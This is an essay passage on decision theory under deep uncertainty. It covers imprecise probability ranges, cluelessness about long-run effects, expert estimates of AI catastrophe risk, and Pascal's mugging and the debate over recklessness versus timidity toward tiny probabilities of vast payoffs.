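| None | 50% | 10–90% |
| 7 heads in 10 | 50% | 40–80% |
| 70 heads in 100 | 50% | 65–72% |

A person who splits belief evenly gives both coins a 50% probability of heads before the first toss. Using a range shows from the start that the person knows more about one coin than the other.

The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of ranges, argues that a single prior also commits people to oddly specific opinions. If someone spreads belief evenly over a coin's possible biases, they must consider every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, equally likely. Their probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, or 16.8%, slightly higher than the 16.7% probability of rolling a one with a fair die. They must think it a mistake to bet on rolling a one instead of on fewer than 17 heads, although they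 know almost nothing about the coin.

Carr replies that a person can have this credence and still doubt that it is the right response to the evidence, so they need not be sure that betting on the die would be a mistake. This answers the charge of overconfidence, but the person still bets on the coin for a reason they do not trust.

A range can also be too wide to learn from. Suppose the set includes a prior that treats the coin as if it had already landed heads once in a million tosses. After 70 heads in 100 real tosses, updating that prior gives heads a probability of only 0.007%. If the set contains every possible prior, some will change even less, and the range will stay at 0–100% however often the coin lands heads. Defenders of ranges therefore have to leave some priors out, which requires judging which ones are reasonable.

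### No support or evidence against

Norton holds that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. He objects that a single number cannot distinguish a lack of support for a claim from evidence against it, because a low probability for the claim always means a high probability for its negation.

For example, suppose a geologist has drilled 49 wells in a valley and found no oil. By Laplace's rule, the next well has a 1 in 51 chance of striking oil, or about 2%. A newcomer knows only that the rock under a hill consists mainly of one of 50 unfamiliar minerals, and gives each a probability of 2%. Both report about the same number, although the geologist has evidence against oil and the newcomer has none for or against any of the minerals.

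If the newcomer uses single probabilities, they also can't give "mineral 1" and "mineral 1 or mineral 2" the same probability unless mineral 2 has a probability of zero. Norton thinks a completely ignorant person should treat the two alike. The newcomer can do so by using the set of all probability functions, which gives a range of 0–100% to each mineral and to every group of minerals except the full list.

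Norton is right that a single probability for a single claim can't distinguish the geologist from the newcomer, but their other credences can. Carr points out that new evidence would move their probabilities by different amounts. One more dry well would barely change the geologist's 2%, while a single rock sample could move the newcomer from 2% to near certainty. On this view, the range repeats information that the person's other credences already contain.

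### White's coin

White, who defends the principle of indifference, devised a case in which a range spreads from one claim to another. Suppose a friend knows whether a certain village has a railway station. You have no idea, and your credence that it does ranges from 10% to 90%. Your friend covers both faces of a fair coin with stickers so you can't tell which is heads. They then write the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side, and toss the coin.

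Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. The coin lands with "yes" facing up. "Yes" is on the heads side if the village has a station and on the tails side if it doesn't, so the coin landed heads if and only if there is a station. You must now have the same credence in heads as in the village having a station. A function that assigned 90% to the station now assigns 90% to heads, and one that assigned 10% to the station now assigns 10% to heads. Your credence in heads has widened from 50% to a range of 10–90%.

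The same thing happens if the coin lands with "no" facing up, so you know before the toss that your credence will widen. White finds this absurd, because you know the coin is fair and the word on the sticker doesn't seem to be evidence of how it landed. Someone who gave the station 50% would still give heads 50% after the toss.

White's case also conflicts with van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires people's present credences to match those they expect to have once they know more. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of ranges must then either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that the right credences in the case are precise.

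A defender can answer that the word is evidence about the toss, but that only someone with an opinion about the station can interpret it. If you had good reason to give the station 90%, you should end up 90% confident in heads. This makes the widening easier to understand, but the widening can still lead to strange choices. Suppose that, after the toss, the friend offers you a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. The ticket is worth $50 to you if you have not looked at the coin, so you should buy it. Once you have looked, it is worth between $10 and $90, and a cautious person might refuse it. Such a person would rather decide without looking, even though looking is free.

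### Elga's bets

Elga objects that nobody has explained how someone with a range should act. He imagines offering a person two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other. With rain tomorrow as the claim, the bets are:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who accepts both bets will gain $5 whatever the weather. Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B does if it is above 40%. A person with a single probability will therefore accept at least one of them. But for a person with a range of 10–80%, the expected value of Bet A is between −$5 and +$12.50, and that of Bet B is between −$7.50 and +$10. Most proposed rules for acting on a range allow this person to refuse both bets and so give up a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who cared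 only about money and knew both bets were coming would refuse both.

He considers several ways to avoid this result. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%, so a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45. But if the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is odd that it should support an exact price. Another is to say that refusing Bet A could narrow the person's range to 60–80%, which would make Bet B attractive. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain, even though choosing a coat provides no evidence about the weather.

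A third option is to refuse Bet A only if you plan to accept Bet B. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting Bet B has the same consequences for her whether or not she has refused Bet A, so he thinks accepting it can't be required if she has refused Bet A and optional if she hasn't.

Isaac Levi, another defender of ranges, accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. A better reply is that Sally knows both bets are coming and can compare complete plans. Refusing both is $5 worse than accepting both under every probability function in her set, so she has a clear reason to rule that out before the first bet. She could commit herself by instructing a broker to accept both. Still, Elga's case shows that people with ranges sometimes have to commit themselves in advance, while people with a single probability can decide on each bet when it is offered.

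### Where the range should end

Carr argues that ranges have the same fault they were meant to cure. If no evidence about the stranger's bag justifies 54% over 55%, no evidence justifies a range of 20–80% over one of 20–80.001%. She considers three replies:

1. Several ranges may be reasonable. But then a defender of single numbers can equally say that several single numbers are reasonable.
2. The range should be 0–100% unless the person knows the physical chance. But people almost never know a chance exactly, so nearly all their uncertain beliefs would have this range, and they could not be more confident of one than another.
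3. The edges of the range are blurred, so some probabilities inside it should get more weight than others. But weights produce an average. With weights of 60% on a probability of 20%, 30% on a probability of 50% and 10% on a probability of 80%, the average is 35%, which is a single number again.

Carr's alternative is to have a single credence while being uncertain whether it is the rational one. She deliberately does not say what that credence should be.

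DiGiovanni accepts that any exact limits are partly arbitrary, but replies that this is no reason to make every other choice arbitrary too. The weights in Carr's third reply would be as hard to justify as the single number they produce. This seems right, because arbitrary limits affect only decisions that depend on a probability near one of them, whereas an arbitrary single number affects every decision. But limits are also hard to get from people, because the ranges they state change with the suggested partition.

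### Acting on a range

Suppose a policy costs 1 and averts a loss of 100 with a probability between 0.2% and 20%. At a probability of p, its net value is 100p − 1, which is −0.8 at the bottom of the range and +19 at the top. The policy breaks even at 1%.

Under a rule called maximality, a person may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every function in the set. The policy has a higher expected value than doing nothing under functions that assign a probability above 1%, and a lower one under those that assign a probability below 1%, so the person may do either. If research raised the bottom of the range from 0.2% to 1.2%, the rule would require the policy, but if it lowered the top from 20% to 5%, the person could still do either.

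The other common rule, maximin, compares the options by their lowest expected value. It always gives an answer here, but the answer depends on what is uncertain. The loss may be uncertain while the policy is sure to prevent it, or the loss may be sure to happen unless an unreliable policy works:

| What has a probability of 0.2–20% | Lowest expected value with the policy | Lowest expected value without it | Choice under maximin |
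|---|---|---|---|
| The loss occurring | −1 | −20 | Adopt the policy |
| The policy working | −100.8 | −100 | Do nothing |

The policy's net value ranges from −0.8 to +19 in both cases, but maximin leads to different choices. A cautious government using this rule would fund the policy if it didn't know how dangerous AI is but trusted the remedy, and would not fund it if it doubted that the remedy works.

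Using the midpoint of the range brings back an old difficulty, because the midpoint depends on the scale. The midpoint of 0.2% and 20% is 10.1% on a linear scale and 2% on a logarithmic one. If the policy costs 1, it is worthwhile at either midpoint. If it costs 5, its expected net value is +5.1 at 10.1% and −3 at 2%.

### Cluelessness

Ranges matter most when an action's effects continue far into the future. In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed what she called cluelessness about such effects. Letting a stranger cross the road delays a few drivers, which may change who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but making the stranger wait is just as likely to lead to that. Greaves thought it reasonable to treat such effects as cancelling out, much as the principle of indifference suggests.

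Other long-run effects have no such symmetry. In 2020, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen compared a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets save lives, but they may also increase population growth, which could strain natural resources, speed up innovation, and change the risk of human extinction. There are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Mogensen argued that maximality permits a donor to choose either charity.

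Suppose bed nets save 10 lives now, while their long-run effects range from 1,000 lives lost to 2,000 saved. The total then ranges from −990 to +2,010. If the nets saved 20 lives now, the total would range from −980 to +2,020, and the donor still couldn't tell whether they do more good than harm. If the donor had instead used a single estimate of exactly zero for the total, saving even one extra life would have made it positive and favored donating.

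DiGiovanni gives a similar example about pausing AI development. A pause could give safety researchers more time, but if only careful developers obeyed it, more reckless ones could catch up. Someone may be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. If an open letter supporting a pause then grew from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, the new signatures would be slightly more evidence for pausing, but not enough to end the person's indecision.

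DiGiovanni concludes that people should not always act on the guess they would give if forced, because needing to make a choice doesn't justify believing any particular number. When a comparison of total consequences permits several options, people can choose among them on other moral grounds, such as a duty to address present atrocities. DiGiovanni argues in a separate series, not in this essay, that beliefs about the far future must be this imprecise. According to the summary in PhilEvents' *CFP* (2026), the series concludes that someone who wants to do the most good has no justified verdict on which action does more good.

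One objection is that superforecasters give precise probabilities for murky political questions and do much better than chance, so a range would throw away information. DiGiovanni answers that their record supports some precision in some subjects, and that nobody has tested forecasts of the far future. This reply is fair and supports wider ranges for distant events, but it doesn't show how wide they should be.

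In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing good effectively, held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays, and Elliott Thornley won first prize (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). His argument applies to cases with more than two options. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true, and your credence in it ranges from under 1% to over 99%. You can save 100 people if it is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble is better than the certain rescue at every probability in that range. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, you save 50 people on average whatever the claim's probability, which is better than saving one for certain.

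Thornley's argument shows that even someone with a very wide range can rule out some actions. He would also permit any action that is uniquely best under at least one probability function in the set. One judge objected that being best under one function is very weak support for an action, because the same action may be terrible under another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function, while another strongly favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

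Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected that under maximality a single function that ranks the options differently from the rest can overturn a verdict. He proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of half the width of each range. For the policy that costs 1, the midpoint is 9.1 and half the width is 9.9. Doing nothing has a value of exactly zero, so the policy scores 9.1/9.9, or 0.92. A score above 1 would mean that the ranges do not overlap. Unlike maximality, the score distinguishes a set in which nearly all functions favour one option from a set that is evenly split. However, it depends even more heavily on the limits of the range. If the top of the policy's range fell from +19 to +1, the score would drop to 0.11.

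The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Critics can still accept DiGiovanni's case for ranges but reject the conclusion about altruism, because the argument's scope depends on the width of the ranges and on the decision rule.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts state how much they don't know instead of hiding it in a single probability. He starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. He distinguishes three quantities:

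- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Only one side of the six definitely has a star, so the belief in a star is 1/6, or 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%.
- Ignorance is the gap between them, 3/6, which corresponds to the three unseen sides.

For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn calculates a probability from the first two alone:

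p = C / (C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides already seen. Two experts with very different views can also arrive at the same probability:

| Case | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly seen die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

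Both experts would answer "25%" in a survey, but the first resembles someone who knows that one ticket in four wins, while the second knows almost nothing. If the policy that costs 1 would certainly prevent a loss of 100, it is worth 24 on the first expert's figures. It is worth between −0.9 and +98.7 on the second expert's figures, if belief and plausibility are treated as the limits of a range. Under maximality, the first expert must support the policy and the second may oppose it.

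The second expert's 25% is also very fragile, since raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 would raise it to 40%. The formula assumes that the unknown part of the evidence would divide in the same proportion as the known part. If we instead split the unknown part evenly between the two outcomes, the second expert's probability rises to 49.9%, and the probability of a star rises from 33% to 42%. Separating out the ignorance shows how much a probability depends on how we choose to divide it, but not which division is right.

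Lohn uses the same method to reinterpret the 2023 disagreement between concerned forecasters, at 25%, and sceptics, at 0.1%. Both groups could have a belief in catastrophe of only 0.05% if the sceptics were about 50% certain that no catastrophe will happen and the concerned group were only 0.15% certain. They would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the forecasters the questions that would test this, but their stated reasons suggest that they disagreed about both kinds of evidence, since the concerned group was impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones.

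Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each estimate is ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict between them.

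Dempster's rule discards the conflict and gives a belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The combined belief can therefore be anything from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst uses. Neither rule suits experts who have read the same papers, because their opinions are not independent.

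Lohn acknowledges that the methods can conflict and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The two extra answers would take little effort to collect and would distinguish the experts in the table from one another.

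He also expects that high plausibility figures may prompt stronger action on AI. Officials should be careful about inferring a need for action from a high plausibility alone, because for the expert with almost no evidence, the plausibility is 99.7% for a catastrophe and 99.9% for no catastrophe.

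## How tiny chances of vast payoffs take over a decision

The policy that costs 1 and averts a loss of 100 is worthwhile at a probability of 20% but not at 0.2%. If the payoff has no upper limit, the probability can matter much less, because a large enough payoff makes the gamble worth taking whether the probability is 20% or one in a trillion.

### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this reasoning to belief in God. If God exists, a believer gains an eternity in heaven, which Pascal treated as infinitely valuable. If not, the believer gives up only some worldly pleasures. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so the wager favours belief even if the probability that God exists is one in a trillion.

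The infinite payoff also makes the wager easy to resist. A rival god might reward only atheists, which would give atheism an infinite expected value too. Hájek points out that, on the usual arithmetic of infinity, even a one-in-a-million chance of taking the wager is worth as much as taking it for certain. Almost anything a person might do then has the same expected value as belief.

Finite payoffs do not have this weakness. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless someone hands over five dollars. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

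Suppose a stranger offers to save 10^40 lives for $5, and you give this a probability of 10^−20. The expected value of paying is

10^−20 × 10^40 = 10^20 lives

That is more than ten billion times the number of people alive today. If you lower the probability to 10^−30, the expected value is still ten billion lives, and the stranger can always offer more.

The chance that paying causes 10^40 deaths could cancel the chance that it saves 10^40 lives, as with the rival god, but only if the two chances were almost identical. If the chance of causing the deaths is 99.99% of the chance of saving the lives, paying still saves 10^16 lives on average. The chances would have to agree to about 20 significant figures for the difference to be worth less than one life. The stranger's promise is at least slight evidence that paying helps, which is a reason not to declare the chances equal by the principle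 of indifference.

### Why a smaller prior does not help

Bigger promises seem to deserve smaller priors. If the probability of a promise to save N lives were never more than 1/N, its expected value could never exceed one life. But the simplicity-weighted priors described earlier, which halve with each extra bit, do not shrink this fast, because a short description can specify a huge number. Yudkowsky uses a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth:

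- 3↑3 = 3³ = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3³) = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below

If one more arrow adds ten bits to the description, it cuts the prior by a factor of about 1,000, but it raises the payoff from 7.6 trillion to a number with too many digits to write down in the observable universe.

A prior could instead penalise hypotheses for the memory needed to simulate them. Yudkowsky objects in *Pascal's Mugging* that such a prior would favour the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a small universe takes less memory to simulate than a large one.

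A prior that shrinks as fast as the payoff grows would defeat the mugger, but it would also prevent people from learning that such an offer was real. In a follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of 10^100. The person hearing the offer gives it a prior probability of less than one in a googolplex. The stranger then snaps their fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Even if this evidence favours the stranger's story by a factor of 10^1,000, the odds against the story have an exponent of at least 10^100, and the evidence reduces it by only 1,000. The person should still be virtually certain that the stranger is lying, and nothing they could see in a lifetime would change that.

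The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that the problem can be worse than a single huge term. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives an input to an unknown environment and receives a whole number in return. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits its observations so far, and these probabilities never fall below some positive computable function. Its utility depends on the number it receives and has no bound. The proof that its expected utilities do not converge goes roughly as follows:

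1. List all computer programs. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the input under consideration.
2. No computable function stays above B forever. If one did, a program could work out its own position in the list and output a number larger than B allows there.
3. Because utility is unbounded, the agent's hypotheses include rules that fit the evidence and have utilities, positive or negative, at least as large as these outputs.
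4. The probabilities of these rules shrink no faster than a computable function. For infinitely many of them, probability times utility is therefore at least 1 in size.
5. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size never settles on a value.

The expected utility of every untried input is therefore undefined. For a computable utility function, expected utilities are guaranteed to converge only if the function is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) adds that a similar agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. It suggests bounding utility or considering fewer hypotheses.

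Nobody considers every computable hypothesis, so the theorem does not apply directly to people. With a finite list, the expected value is defined but arbitrary. Suppose the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and a payoff of four lives saved, and each later one is half as probable but has four times the payoff. The hypotheses add 2, 4, 8 and so on to the expected value. The last one always contributes more than half of the total, and adding another roughly doubles the total. The expected value therefore depends mainly on where the person stopped listing.

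### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach the same kind of gamble as the mugger's without a wild story, through a series of sensible choices with known probabilities. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems well worth the risk, so the person accepts. The devil then keeps making offers, each time multiplying the prize by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

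| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10^10 | 99.0% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades, the person has swapped a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that almost certainly gives nothing, and dies that night, even though every trade multiplied the expected number of years by 9.99. All the trades offered the same terms, so it is hard to say which one the person should have refused.

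Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, there is a finite payoff so large that getting it with that probability is better.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there is some payoff and some slight fall for which no finite increase in the payoff can compensate.
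- Non-transitivity: some option A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof generalises the devil's method:

1. Suppose a theory is not timid. Then, for some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in probability.
2. Start with any sure payoff. Lower its probability slightly and increase the payoff until the new deal is better than the old one. Then repeat.
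3. A finite number of slight falls leads from certainty to any positive probability. With cuts of 0.1%, it takes about 27,600 deals to reach one in a trillion.
4. Each deal is better than the one before. If the theory is transitive, the last deal is better than the original sure payoff.
5. This works for any starting payoff and any final probability, so the theory is reckless.

Giving up transitivity is a drastic solution. Someone who preferred each new ticket to the one before it, but the first ticket to the final one, might pay a small fee for every trade and end up with their original ticket. Most of the debate is therefore about whether to accept timidity or recklessness.

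For anyone who ranks options by expected value, the choice depends on whether value has an upper limit. Write V(x) for the value of a payoff x. A probability p of getting y is better than getting x for sure exactly when

p × V(y) > V(x), or equivalently V(y) > V(x)/p

If value is unbounded, some y always meets this condition, so the theory is reckless. For example, if every life counts equally, a one-in-a-million chance must save more than a billion lives to beat the certainty of saving 1,000. If value has a ceiling, a sure payoff worth more than half of it is better than a 50% chance of any payoff, so the theory is not reckless. Classical utilitarianism puts no limit on the value of saving lives, so combining it with expected value leads to recklessness.

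### Gambles better than all their prizes

Recklessness conflicts with principles that seem almost indisputable. In the St Petersburg gamble, which dates from the eighteenth century, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite.

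A person who follows expected value would therefore swap any prize for a new ticket. Someone who had just won 1,048,576 units would give them up for a ticket with only a 1 in 524,288 chance of winning at least that much. If two people held tickets for separate gambles, the first would prefer their own unplayed ticket to any prize the second could win, even though the two tickets are equally good before either gamble is played.

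Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces this problem, even if it rejects expected value. For any starting payoff, recklessness guarantees a first prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the starting payoff for sure. There is also a second prize so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize for sure, and so on. A gamble that offers all these prizes with these probabilities is at least as good as its 1/4 chance of the second prize alone, which is better than the first prize for sure. The same reasoning shows that the gamble is better than every prize it offers.

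A reckless theory must therefore violate one of two principles. The first is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The second is that an option is better than a gamble if it is better than every possible result of that gamble. Theories with bounded value can satisfy both.

### Infinite payoffs

Recklessness about finite payoffs also leads back to Pascal's wager. For any sure finite payoff, a reckless person prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some much larger finite payoff. The same chance of an infinite payoff must be at least as good. The person therefore prefers any positive probability of an infinite payoff to any sure finite payoff.

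Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. It can use its resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its people are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue even as their hopes shrink towards zero. Recklessness may do less damage in ordinary life, because helping civilisation survive and flourish probably raises the chances of both finite and infinite goods. But the reasons for acting become strange. The main reason to avoid smoking would be the chance of living long enough for someone to discover how to provide infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

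Part of the trouble with infinite payoffs comes from treating them all as the same infinity. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) proposes using the hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary numbers to include infinities of different sizes. The value of an infinite sum then depends on how its running total grows. An eternity worth 1 unit a year has running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls its value ω. An eternity worth 2 units a year has totals of 2, 4, 6 and so on, so its value is 2ω. A probability p of the first eternity is worth pω.

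This answers Hájek's objection to the wager, because a one-in-a-million chance of heaven is now worth a millionth as much as a certainty of it. It also lets people compare gambles with infinite expected values. If we add up the St Petersburg gamble's expected value in order of prize size, the total is 3 for prizes up to 8 and 10 for prizes up to 1,024. The total grows as the logarithm of the largest prize included, so the gamble is worth about log₂ ω. That is infinite but smaller than any positive fraction of ω, so any chance of heaven is worth more than the gamble.

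However, Ord notes that the answer depends on the order in which we add the terms. If we add up the same gamble by the number of coin tosses it takes to win, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives ω. The gamble is then better than a 50% chance of heaven. Some hyperreal sums also depend on an arbitrary choice in how mathematicians construct the hyperreal numbers.

Even where Ord's method gives a clear answer, tiny probabilities can still dominate the decision, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of ω exceeds every finite value. Ord accepts this and suspects that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that choosing the worse option may be permissible. People could then permissibly refuse the mugger, but they would still be wrong to think that refusing is better.

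### The case for accepting recklessness

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life, or on research into running minds on an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is better even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

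Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts their intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat 1% as zero are poor judges of 1 in 10^100. This weakens the intuition against recklessness, but the intuition that each of the devil's trades is worth taking also involves enormous numbers.

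Wilkinson's other arguments are about the problems with refusing long shots. Suppose someone prefers saving 1,000 lives for sure to a one-in-a-million chance of saving any finite number, but prefers a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^12 lives to saving one for sure. Multiplying both numbers of lives in the second choice by 1,000 reverses the preference, which is odd if every life counts the same. The person could avoid this by refusing the long shot however small the sure gain. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

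Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing to let tiny chances of vast payoffs take over can also make a choice depend on events it does not affect. A small example, based on a proof in Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), shows how. Someone can save one life for sure or take a 20% chance of saving six. Nothing they do affects a distant galaxy, but its population is linked to the gamble. The galaxy has no inhabitants if the gamble would pay off, and otherwise has one, two, three, four or five, with equal probability.

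| Total lives, near and far | Chance with the sure option | Chance with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 80% | 84% |
| At least 3 | 64% | 68% |
| At least 4 | 48% | 52% |
| At least 5 | 32% | 36% |
| 6 | 16% | 20% |

Once we include the galaxy, the gamble is at least as likely as the alternative to reach any given total, and more likely to reach most of them. This makes the gamble better under stochastic dominance, a principle that even most critics of expected value accept. If the galaxy should make no difference to the choice, the gamble must also be better without it. The same method works for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000,001 lives, with a million possible populations for the galaxy. It also works for any smaller chance, so a person who ignores the galaxy ends up recklessly accepting such gambles, however unlikely they are to succeed.

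Wilkinson's version uses uncertainty about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, which has no link to the gamble. If someone rejects recklessness, there is some long shot they do not consider better than a sure good. But with enough uncertainty about the Indus Valley, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching any given total value, so they must prefer it. Yet they know they would stop preferring it if archaeologists settled how well life went there, whatever the answer. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than recklessness.

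People who reject recklessness may have to act recklessly anyway if they are not certain they are right. Suppose someone gives 99% credence to a theory that caps value at 100, and 1% to a theory in which each life adds 1 without limit. If they average the two theories as they would average ordinary risks, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^20 lives scores about a million, while a guaranteed benefit can add at most 99 through the first theory. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result. They note that it may instead be a reason not to average moral theories, since a person could simply follow the theory they find most probable.

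### The same principles against recklessness

Russell finds that the general principles behind the galaxy and Indus Valley arguments contradict recklessness. The galaxy argument relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that saves w lives, where w is 2, 4, 8 and so on. A bonus coin, which has no effect on W, determines the results of two more gambles, X and Y:

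| Gamble | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X has a 1/2 chance of saving one life, a 1/4 chance of saving three, a 1/8 chance of saving seven, and so on. At each probability, X saves one life fewer than W, so W is better than X, and W is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and W again in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But both combinations save exactly 2w lives whatever happens. If only the number of lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true.

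The Indus Valley argument makes it look absurd to reject recklessness. It relies on the principle that an option is not better now if, whatever you learned, it would not be better. But recklessness breaks this principle, so the principle also gives a reason to reject recklessness. If every prize in one St Petersburg gamble is slightly larger than in another, separate one, the gamble with the larger prizes is better. But once you learn what it paid, which is always a finite amount, it is worse than the other gamble, whatever the amount.

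A defender can restrict separability to gambles with a finite number of possible results. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and it still supports recklessness if gains in one place can always make up for losses in another. Russell asks why anyone should trust it once the general version has failed. One answer is that many rules hold for finite sums but fail for infinite ones. Reordering an infinite sum can change its total, for example, but this leads nobody to doubt that finite sums can be reordered safely. This is a reasonable defence for the devil's tickets, which each have only two possible results. It is weaker for decisions about the far future, because Russell thinks there are infinitely many live possibilities for what the universe is like. He does not know whether recklessness is true, and thinks it is too early to be confident of any of the alternatives.

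## Ways to limit the pull of tiny probabilities

Few people would pay a stranger $5 for a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving 10^40 lives, although the expected value is 10^20 lives. Some proposals try to justify refusing by lowering the probability or the value of the payoff, and others by changing the rule that combines the two.

### Opposite payoffs

Denis Diderot, an eighteenth-century French philosopher, remarked that an imam could argue for Islam exactly as Pascal had argued for Christianity. This became known as the many-gods objection. Suppose there are three possible gods. Two reward only their own worshippers, the third rewards only atheists, and each reward is worth 10^30 units. If each god has a probability of 10^−9, worshipping either of the first two has an expected reward of 10^21 units, and so does atheism. Because these expected rewards are equal, the choice depends only on worldly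 pleasures.

A slight imbalance undoes this, as with the stranger's offer. If a historical document makes the first god 1% more likely than the third, worshipping the first god is better by 10^19 units. The result also depends on which gods are listed. Adding a fourth, equally likely god who rewards every kind of worship makes either kind of worship twice as good as atheism.

Infinite payoffs don't cancel even when gains and losses are equally likely. The philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) that if an option carries a chance of both an infinite gain and an infinite loss, we can't use expected value to compare it with any other option.

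Cancellation is reasonable when someone has a positive reason to think two opposite effects are equally likely, as with the drivers delayed by a pedestrian. Without such a reason, a person could use a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance that paying the stranger kills 10^40 people is between 90% and 110% of the chance that it saves them. The expected value of paying then runs from −10^19 to +10^19 lives, so maximality permits refusing. But it also permits paying, and it would permit almost anything if every act had possibilities like these.

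### A ceiling on value

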